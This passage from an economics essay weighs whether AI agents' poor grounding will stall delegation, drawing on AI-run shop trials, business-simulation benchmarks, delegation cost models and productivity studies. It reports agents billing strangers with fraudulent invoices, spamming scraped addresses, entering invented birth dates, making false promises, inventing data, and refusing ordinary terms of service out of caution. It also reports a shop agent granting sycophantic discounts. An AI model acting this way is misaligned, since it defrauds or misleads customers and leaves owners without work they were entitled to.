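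Mona was much worse at buying supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas explained the problem, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also reports orders for 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

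Early reports on the café's finances conflicted. PYMNTS based the title of *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) on the first two weeks. In the same month, the Associated Press reported sales of $5,700 and less than $5,000 left in the budget, though much of the spending had gone on one-time set-up costs. Those costs can't explain the later results. In November the café still made no profit, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

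Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop except marketing for Andon Labs. That is harsh, but the publicity does affect the sales evidence, because some visitors come to see an AI run a shop. An ordinary shop with the same stock might sell even less.

### A simulated company with hidden customers

A simulation can cover a longer period and be run more than once. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. An agent writes code to search the company's databases and use 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research or negotiate with large customers. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run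 ends.

The simulator hides most of the information that would help the agent. It contains 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, and subscribes if the product is good enough for the price. The agent never sees these limits, how satisfied customers are, how likely they are to cancel, or when competitors will improve their products. It sees roughly what a real manager would, such as subscriptions, cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

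This tests a world model because the agent has to work out the hidden facts from their effects. For example, the expected number of new prospective customers in a group on a given day is roughly

reputation × market saturation × season × social media reaction × demand surge × (advertising + word of mouth)

The agent knows what it spends on advertising and can count new customers, though the count is noisy. If the count falls the week after the agent changes its adverts, the new adverts may be worse, slow customer support may have hurt the company's reputation a month earlier, or few people may be left to reach. Each cause calls for a different response. Many effects also take weeks to appear, and customers' tastes drift in the meantime.

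Almost all outcomes follow from fixed rules of this kind. In Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation by Andon Labs, a language model plays the suppliers, and an agent can sometimes gain by making promises that no real supplier would believe.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results from the July 2026 version of their paper:

| Manager | Cash at end of best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
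|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | none | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – | 500 |

Each of the other ten models either went bankrupt in every run or ended its best run with less than the $1 million it started with. Sol made a large profit in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so an owner who put it in charge would be risking the company. Even Sol's successful run would disappoint a real owner, because the business had no customers left by day 420. The test counts only the final cash, so losing them did not lower Sol's score.

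The fixed rule sets prices and usage limits once, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. This simple plan beat all of the models. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers tried many versions of the rule in the simulator and reported the best one. The models had no such trial runs, and a real company can't replay its first 500 days to find out which prices would have worked.

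Chen and colleagues also measured how well some of the agents understood the company. When asked to forecast cash four weeks ahead, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were much more accurate in the early weeks than three weaker models. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, and random guessing would find it 20% of the time. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more than 20% of their advertising spending into the best channel, while the three weaker models put in less. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at a particular group, and Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on such improvements, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

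The agents that understood the company better also ran it better, which is the best support for step 2 in any of the trials. But this is only a correlation among a few models that differ in many other ways, and performance also depended on the software the models ran in. When the researchers ran Fable 5 and Sol inside their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse.

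### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Two later trials gave AI agents real money and let them choose their own business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial that gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to stay idle for most of the trial, in one case for more than 40 hours straight.

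Andon Labs set stricter rules for MMM-Bench, which began on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Their equipment included a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take card payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

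All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The average loss was $89 for Astra, $203 for Fable and $256 for Neon. The true losses were larger because these figures leave out the cost of running the models.

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, declined to accept any website's terms of service for its businesses, and asked people for help 21 times, although the trial did not allow human help. It also read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That was correct for the ranking, because a business that never opened would have beaten all 15.

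Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and took in about $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. But it spent more than that on advertising. The funeral business took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Only 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses that people run.

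Neon made one sale, for $128. It worked more independently than the other two, partly because it was less scrupulous. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

### Which failures would a better world model cure?

Many of the failures in these trials involved wrong beliefs, but the agents went wrong in different ways. Mona did not predict what an oven would do to eggs, which is the kind of mistake LeCun would expect. The order probably had a simpler cause. Mona may well have known that eggs need cooking, but it either didn't know or ignored that the Stockholm café had no stove. No model learns local facts like that, or like the rent on Union Street, in training.

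In other cases the agent had the right information and lost it. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona forgot past orders once they no longer fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, much as the Manhattan network lost track of its position on a good map. A better memory inside the model would help, but so would a stock list that the agent has to check before ordering. In Project Vend, showing Claudius what each item had cost was meant to prevent sales at a loss, and it required no change to the model.

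Invented facts are harder to fix this way. World Journal's *全美首家AI設計經營商店金山開業 只招2名人類員工協助* reports that Luna told an NBC reporter it had ordered tea, then emailed a few minutes later to say that the shop didn't sell tea and that it didn't know why it had said that. Luna had access to the correct information but didn't check it before speaking.

A second group of failures came from eagerness to please. Claudius could explain why its discounts were a bad idea but kept giving them. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. A more accurate model of the shop's finances would not have helped much, because the agent was not putting profit first. A better model of people would have helped somewhat, since Claudius might have realized that its customers were joking or lying. But different training would probably have helped more,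 as would a checkout that blocks sales below cost.

Astra had nearly the opposite problem. It wouldn't accept any terms of service, so it couldn't open the accounts a business needs, however much it knew about customers. It is harder to tell whether a poor model of the market also led it to do almost nothing. Andon Labs attributed that decision more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra may have wrongly expected too few sales, or its model may have been fine and training had made it wary of spending other people's money.

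Some obstacles had nothing to do with the agent's abilities. An AI cannot honestly enter a date of birth on a sign-up form. Luna could not sign an employment contract, so Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. The economist Emrah Karakaya told the Associated Press that nobody has settled who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. A perfect world model would not remove these obstacles, but most of them would hardly affect an established company, which already has bank accounts, licences and people who can sign things.

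Qwen's invoices don't belong in any of these groups. Qwen may have correctly predicted that some strangers pay invoices without reading them. A better world model would have let it identify those strangers, which would have made it more harmful.

Nobody has counted the failures by type, so any estimate of the share that a better world model would prevent is a guess. Such a model would probably stop most of the absurd purchases and improve the spending on adverts, but it would do less about the discounts and almost nothing about the legal obstacles. A defender of the stall argument could fairly reply that owners care only whether an agent loses money, not why. But the argument then depends on faults that developers can often fix with a checklist, a database or different training, as they did between the two phases of Project Vend.

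### No human comparison, and a harder job than most

None of the trials included people doing the same job. If 15 human founders had been given $1,000 and 77 hours, most of them might well have lost money too. The San Francisco shop lost about $40,000 in its first five months, which is close to its rent for that period, and a new shop under a human manager might have done no better. In the second version of Vending-Bench, a skilled person with a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, but that figure is an estimate by Andon Labs and nobody measured it.

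The trials were also short or small. Seventy-seven hours is too little time to build a reputation or learn much from early customers. In CEO-Bench, three models made a profit over 500 days, but none of the models that Chen and colleagues tested over 50 days ended with more money than it started with. MMM-Bench ranks models on only five businesses each, and leaving out the funeral business would cut Fable's average loss from $203 to about $128. There was only one shop and one café, and each began with a model that others have since overtaken. The customers were unusual as well. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where many customers know how to manipulate a language model and enjoy doing it.

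Few firms want what these trials tested, which is a more basic problem for the stall argument. An agent that runs a whole business alone has to find an idea, attract customers, handle money and notice its own mistakes, and one weak skill can ruin the rest. Most companies give AI a narrower task and keep people involved. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports an analysis by Ramp, a corporate card provider, of when its customers use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Sundays accounted for 6.3% of their weekly use, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and about the same as the Sunday share of card purchases. Ramp's economists infer that employees still start and supervise most of the work, since agents running on their own would keep running on weekends.

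An agent that can't run a whole business may still do parts of the job well enough. Luna found and hired staff, Mona obtained the permits for a café, and Fable sold technical reports to builders within four days of starting from nothing. An established company could hand over any of these tasks without making an AI its chief executive. It could also copy the second phase of Project Vend, where the agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with the customers, and a person approved each purchase. That person could veto spending, but the agent would decide almost everything else.

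## When does it pay to delegate to an AI that makes more mistakes?

A cheap enough AI can be worth delegating to even if it makes more mistakes than people do, contrary to step 1 of the stall argument, which assumes that AI has to outperform people before anyone delegates to it. How many extra mistakes are acceptable depends on how much a mistake harms the person who decides whether to delegate.

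### A model of one decision

Suppose a manager needs a large number of similar decisions, such as rulings on insurance claims, and wants to spend as little as possible. The expected cost of each decision is

cost = c + p × B

Here c is the cost of making the decision, p is the probability of an error, and B is the borne loss, the dollar amount of the damage that falls on the manager. The manager picks the option with the lowest total.

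In an invented example, a person costs $40 a case and makes mistakes in 2% of cases, while an AI costs $1 a case and makes mistakes in 6%. The AI saves $39 a case but makes four more mistakes per hundred cases, so it is cheaper overall as long as B, the cost of a mistake, is below $39 ÷ 0.04, or $975.

The low price is plausible. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 hired professionals with four AI agents on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents' work was worse, but it cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. At the same discounts, the AI in the example would cost between $1.52 and $3.84 a case. Even at the higher price, it would pay to delegate to the AI if B were below $904.

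The manager can also pay someone to check the AI's work. Suppose a $10 check catches two thirds of the AI's errors, and correcting them costs nothing extra. The checked AI then costs $11 and errs 2% of the time. The check prevents four errors per hundred cases, so it pays only if B is above $250. Having a person do the work alone is never the best option, because the checked AI makes just as many errors and costs $29 less.

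If the check catches only one third of the errors, the checked AI errs 4% of the time. The check then saves money only when B is above $500, and the person alone is the cheapest option when B is above $1,450.

Now suppose that an error does $2,000 of damage in total but the manager bears only a tenth of it, so B is $200.

| Option | Price | Error rate | Cost to the manager | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
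| Person alone | $40 | 2% | $44 | $80 |
| AI alone | $1 | 6% | $13 | $121 |
| AI, check catches two thirds | $11 | 2% | $15 | $51 |
| AI, check catches one third | $11 | 4% | $19 | $91 |

The manager chooses the AI alone, at $13, although it has the highest full cost. Leaving out the better check saves the manager $2 a case but costs everyone together an extra $70.

If B is $200, the AI alone is cheaper than the person unless it errs in more than 21.5% of cases. If B is $10,000, the limit is about 2.4%, barely above the person's error rate. Step 1 is therefore far from true when the manager loses little from each error, but becomes nearly true as that loss grows.

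In this model, poor grounding raises p. Unless it makes the AI useless, it stops delegation only where errors do serious damage, harm the person who chose to delegate, and are hard to check for. If they are easy to check for, the manager hires a reviewer and keeps the AI.

### Who pays for the errors

A change in American food benefits shows how much it matters who bears the loss from mistakes. Under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), state agencies decide who receives benefits and how much, but the federal government has historically paid for them in full. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), starting in October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of the benefit bill. This could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

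States are now looking for ways to catch errors, such as reviewing cases a second time before paying. Human caseworkers make these errors, so the same reasoning applies without AI. But some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. Decision-makers who bear more of the loss from errors have more reason to avoid them, and one way is to stop serving people whose cases are difficult.

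At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, errors do very little harm to the decision-maker. Companies that buy old debts sue the debtors there, and only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. If the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys spend about four minutes checking whether the request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the court should have reduced the amount.

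The court made these mistakes without AI, which complicates the example above. When errors fall on absent strangers, people also take less care or have less time, so the human error rate may be well above 2%. An assistant built on GPT-4.1, now an older model, was more accurate than unaided law students on all seven requirements in the study, although the students had up to ten minutes per case. When decision-makers bear little of the loss from errors, they can easily hand decisions to a bad AI, but a mediocre AI may also be an improvement.

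The employee who decides to use an AI may not bear the full loss from its mistakes, even when the firm does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's main numerical example, the employee succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 8 to the employee and 14 to the employer, while a failure is worth −6 and −12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the employee's effort, for instance through pay.

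Suppose the effort of doing a task by hand lowers its value to an employee by 3, and the employee is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Working by hand is then worth 1.5 to the employee on average, and using the AI unchecked is worth 3.1. The employee would choose the AI without being lazy or mistaken about it, even though the value to the employer falls from 6.6 to 4.9.

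Huang and colleagues also show that such choices change abruptly. In their model, the employee's best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, so a slight change in skill or incentives can flip it. The same is true in the insurance example. If the manager's share of the damage rose from 10% to just over 12.5%, B would pass $250 and the manager would start paying for the better check. This helps the stall argument a little, because modest changes in liability could sometimes prevent a lot of harm.

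Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose, in another invented example, that the AI causes a $1 million loss in one case out of 10,000, and that a person would have avoided it. This adds $100 to the average cost of a case, more than enough to make the person the better choice. But a firm with only $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it has reason to count only $10 per case. AI agents may be especially unreliable about rare events, which are also the events where a small firm bears the smallest share of the loss.

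### How much a check catches, and what it costs

The catch rates of one third and two thirds are both plausible. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment in which tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with the help of an AI's labels. When the label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI labels did better on those questions, so the wrong labels misled people.

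Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 61% of participants adopted it. Those who rejected it gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

Designing the AI to show people its evidence can help a lot. The court assistant showed reviewers the exact passages behind each recommendation, and they caught most of its mistakes and worked 25.9% faster than reviewers without it. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people the evidence an AI had found, without its verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

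These methods work only if the evidence is available. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which an AI reads every SNAP file and points out discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Under the main assumptions, reviewing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with the AI's flags. But the simulated AI could not flag income from a job the applicant had never mentioned, because nothing in the file showed it. A person rereading the same file to check the AI's work would miss it too. For errors caused by poor grounding, a useful check often requires new evidence, gathered by phoning the employer or counting the stock, which costs more than reading a file.

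Sometimes checking an AI's work takes longer than doing the work without it. When the professionals studied by Wang and colleagues used AI to automate their tasks, they became 17.7% slower, largely because of the time they spent checking and debugging. If checking took that long in the insurance example, the manager wouldn't buy the checked AI. The choice would be between the person and the unchecked AI, and the dividing line would again be $975. The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may need less debugging.

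Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking to become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. They argue that computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while checking the results depends on scarce human time. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, deploying AI unchecked becomes "privately rational", and everyone else bears the hidden losses. They also warn that automating junior work leaves fewer people who can learn to check. Using a second AI to check may not solve the problem, because the two can share blind spots, as Claudius and its AI manager did in Anthropic's office shop.

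Cheaper AI alone would not cause this in the insurance example. The check pays above $250 whether the AI costs $1 or one cent, because the AI costs the same with or without the check. Checking would become less attractive if AI took on longer tasks whose results took longer to verify, as Catalini and colleagues expect.

It would also become less attractive if the AI improved. Suppose a new version errs 3% of the time instead of 6%. The better check now prevents only two errors per hundred cases, so it pays only if B is above $500. A manager with a B of $400 would have checked the old version, letting through errors in 2% of cases. The same manager leaves the new version unchecked and lets through 3%. Huang and colleagues likewise find that better AI can lower the value of some employees' work to the employer. Progress in world models could therefore increase the number of uncaught errors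 for a while, even as each system became more accurate.

One consideration favours keeping some checks even when the stakes are low. Errors can build on one another, as when a wrong stock count leads to a wrong order and then to a wrong forecast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a as the share of actions that nobody reviews, r as the cost of a review, h as the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β as the rate at which errors spread. The average cost per action is then

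(1 − a) × r + a × h × (1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the firm should review every action when the harm, h, is greater than the cost of a review, r, and none when h is smaller. If errors do spread and h is smaller than r, the best share to leave unreviewed is (r − h) ÷ (2βh), capped at 1. In the worked case, where h is a third of r, this share is 0.78, so the firm should review about a fifth of the actions. A poorly grounded AI would probably have a high β, since nothing corrects its records between reviews. But a firm that counts only its own losses in h will still review too little from everyone else's point of view.

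### Technology that is only just good enough

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that replaces workers while barely raising productivity, such as automated customer service. They argue that such technologies threaten jobs and wages more than brilliant ones do.

They start from the fact that total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation reduces labour's share because machines take over tasks people used to do. It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and creates demand for people in the remaining tasks. If automation cuts labour's share from 60% to 57%, for example, output has to grow by about 5.3% to keep total wages the same. A brilliant technology may raise output that much, but a so-so one won't.

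In the insurance example, the AI is a so-so technology when B is $900. The person then costs the manager $58 a case and the unchecked AI costs $55. The manager saves only about 5% by switching, but the person still loses the job, as they would if the AI were far better. This matters for gradual disempowerment because people lose some of the influence that came from being needed, and society gains very little in return.

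Some savings are only costs that the firm has moved elsewhere. Acemoglu's other examples include self-checkout tills and automated phone menus, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. At a self-checkout, customers do the scanning for free, so the shop's accounts show lower costs even though much of the work remains. Similarly, the insurance manager's $13 leaves out most of the damage from errors.

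Acemoglu has also described a case where the company that chose to automate bore the losses. According to MIT Sloan, Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. The stall argument predicts this outcome. The faults held up Tesla's own production, so the company could hardly overlook them or shift the losses to someone else.

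Displacement need not be permanent, because new technology also creates new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss from automation grew to 0.7% a year and the gain from new tasks shrank to 0.35%. Productivity growth slowed over the same period, as one would expect if much of the automation was "so-so", meaning that it replaced workers but raised productivity only slightly. The economists inferred these figures indirectly, from changes in labour's share of income within industries.

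Acemoglu also expects AI to have modest effects. In Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*, he estimates that it will add around 1.5% to GDP over ten years and says that most firms using it see no real gains yet. He expects manufacturing and construction to take longer to automate, partly because AI understands spatial and causal relationships poorly. But on his own theory, AI can displace many workers while raising productivity only slightly, so his forecast is weaker support for the stall argument than it seems.

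### Results that are easy to measure

So far, I have assumed that the manager knows the AI's true error rate. In practice, managers know only about the errors that show up in their figures. Suppose those figures include all of the person's errors but only half of the AI's. The AI then appears to err 3% of the time, and it looks cheaper than the person until B reaches $3,900, four times the true limit of $975. AI errors may well be harder to see, since Wang and colleagues found agents inventing data to produce plausible results.

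In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a more general version of this problem. He argues that machine learning is much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure over short periods, because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that score well. For example, trial and error can reveal how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is much harder because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Similarly, a police force can use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any crime.

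Christiano adds that institutions already favour what they can measure, and that AI would strengthen this tendency until easily measured goals determined society's direction. A company would choose the system that scored better on such measures, and its competitors would have to do the same.

This differs from the failure that the stall argument predicts. Christiano's systems are very competent and fail people because they pursue the wrong goal. But the two problems can occur together. An AI that gets constant feedback on reported crimes will have a well-grounded model of the reports but may have a poor model of crime itself. Its mistakes about crime then don't make it look worse, so the police force has no obvious reason to stop using it.

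In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano) says that video of the world might still look fine to people after things had gone badly wrong. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. Shulman's objection, like Tom Davidson's hope that well-aligned AI would warn people of trouble, relies on capable AI, so it doesn't support the stall argument.

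### Would better rivals win the customers back?

One objection is that customers punish bad work. If an insurer's AI mishandles claims, customers can move to an insurer that makes fewer mistakes. The lost business raises the first insurer's borne loss, so it has to improve or close.

Suppose the customer in the example bears the $1,800 of damage that the manager doesn't. The unchecked AI then costs the customer an average of $108 per case, and the AI with the better check costs $36. A rival that pays for the better check spends $2 more per case and saves the customer $72. If customers know this, the rival can charge more and still take most of the market.

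A rival that used only people would also beat the unchecked AI, since it would save customers the same $72 at an extra cost of $31. But it would lose to the rival with the checked AI, which offers the same quality for less. So even when competition on quality works perfectly, it brings people back as reviewers, and they return to making the decisions themselves only if checks are poor or expensive. It is doubtful that a reviewer who sees only what the AI presents still determines the decision.

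Customers also have to recognise good work, and often they can't. Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that sellers in such markets can exploit this knowledge at the customer's expense. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses the standard model, in which experts compete for customers. The model predicts a total market income of 12 units without special rules and 24 with rules such as liability for bad service. The experts compete in both cases, so competition alone does not produce the better result.

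Firms may also compete mainly on price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI. In this model, fiercer price competition directly reduces quality because lower prices reduce the incentive to invest in a better product, while fiercer competition on quality always benefits consumers. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services, models a cheaper law firm that challenges an expensive one. By adopting AI, the challenger can both lower its costs and win new business, depending on what adoption costs and how much business is open to competition. Customers may therefore leave a firm that relies on careful human experts.

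The objection holds where the people harmed are customers who can tell which seller makes fewer errors and can switch to it. Much of business meets these conditions reasonably well, especially where customers buy often and faults show quickly. But a defendant in a debt case didn't choose the court, and a family that gets too little in food benefits can't apply to a competing office.

Some losses don't fall on any particular customer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but the workers then spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue. Each firm bears only part of that loss, so it automates more than would be best for all the firms together. In the model, this happens even if firms foresee the result, and a voluntary agreement to hold back would fail because every firm would gain by breaking it. A rival can't correct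 this by offering customers a better product, because the product doesn't cause the harm. The same is true of the loss of human influence, which customers wouldn't detect by comparing firms' error rates.

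## Do companies notice AI's failures and pull back?

Steps 3 and 4 of the stall argument assume that people see AI's failures, blame the AI for them, and take decisions back when the failures do enough harm. Companies sometimes do this, but workers are poor judges of whether AI helps them, and two well-known companies that pulled back were giving AI more work within a year.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

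The best evidence on whether people notice AI's failures comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal odds.

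They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, they would have thought they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent 119. The team also asked for forecasts from economists and machine-learning experts, who predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

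The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They also saw plenty of the AI's mistakes, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code. But they didn't realise how much time this took. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare it with. A manager who has introduced AI across a department has the same problem.

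Poor grounding probably contributed to the slowdown. The programmers reported that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The stall argument relies on this kind of failure, yet experts who dealt with it every day misjudged how much it slowed them down. The trial was small, though, and the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may well speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects.

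METR (2026) followed this with a trial of 57 programmers, starting in August 2025 and using newer tools. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, although neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

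So AI seems to have gone from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up within about a year. Many of those in the first trial kept using the AI code editor because they hadn't noticed the slowdown, so they were still using AI when it became worth using. If they had noticed and given up on AI, that would have been a small stall.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

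### Poor work that lands on a colleague

Employees can also save time with AI but waste a colleague's. "Workslop" is AI-written work that looks polished but is of little use to the recipient. BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed about 1,000 American desk workers in September 2025. 40% thought they had received workslop in the past month, and on average they estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Of this workslop, 40% came from coworkers and 18% went from staff up to their managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

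These figures are rough, since the recipients were guessing which documents came from an AI, and people sent each other useless documents before AI could write them. Still, the sender of workslop has little reason to stop using AI, because the recipient bears most of the loss.

The recipient may complain but often can't tell what went wrong. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that, in a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. The researchers point out that this makes AI errors hard to identify and correct. If a report contains an invented figure, the manager will probably blame the employee who signed it, but step 3 requires the manager to blame the AI.

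Senior people may also see less of the trouble AI causes. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among middle managers and ordinary employees who use AI, 47% reported at least one strain from it, such as mental fatigue or feeling overwhelmed by the amount of AI output. Among executives and senior managers, 31% did. In BetterUp's survey, however, 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of other staff.

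### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that regretted replacing people with AI. In 2024, it announced that its customer service chatbot did the work of 700 people, and by December it had hired nobody for a year. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, changed his mind in May 2025. He said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". It was therefore recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

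This roughly matches steps 3 and 4, and it took about a year. But the retreat was small. The new scheme had two freelance agents at that point, and Klarna still wasn't replacing most employees who left. The failure was also milder than the headlines made it sound. The technology writer Gergely Orosz had tested the bot and found that it recited the company's help pages accurately, then quickly passed him on to a person. According to OODA Loop, the bot couldn't tell customers why Klarna had rejected them for certain services when it was new.

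The chatbot's share of the work kept growing. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported 49% fewer employees than three years earlier and about twice the revenue. Siemiatkowski now describes AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". He expects the workforce of about 3,000 to fall below 2,000 by 2030, Customer Experience Dive reports. These claims come from a company that advertises itself as "AI-first", but they leave little doubt that Klarna is handing more work to AI.

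Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself much faster, under pressure from its staff. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. But staff could see that calls were increasing. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the cuts in August. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had apologised to the employees and should have been more thorough.

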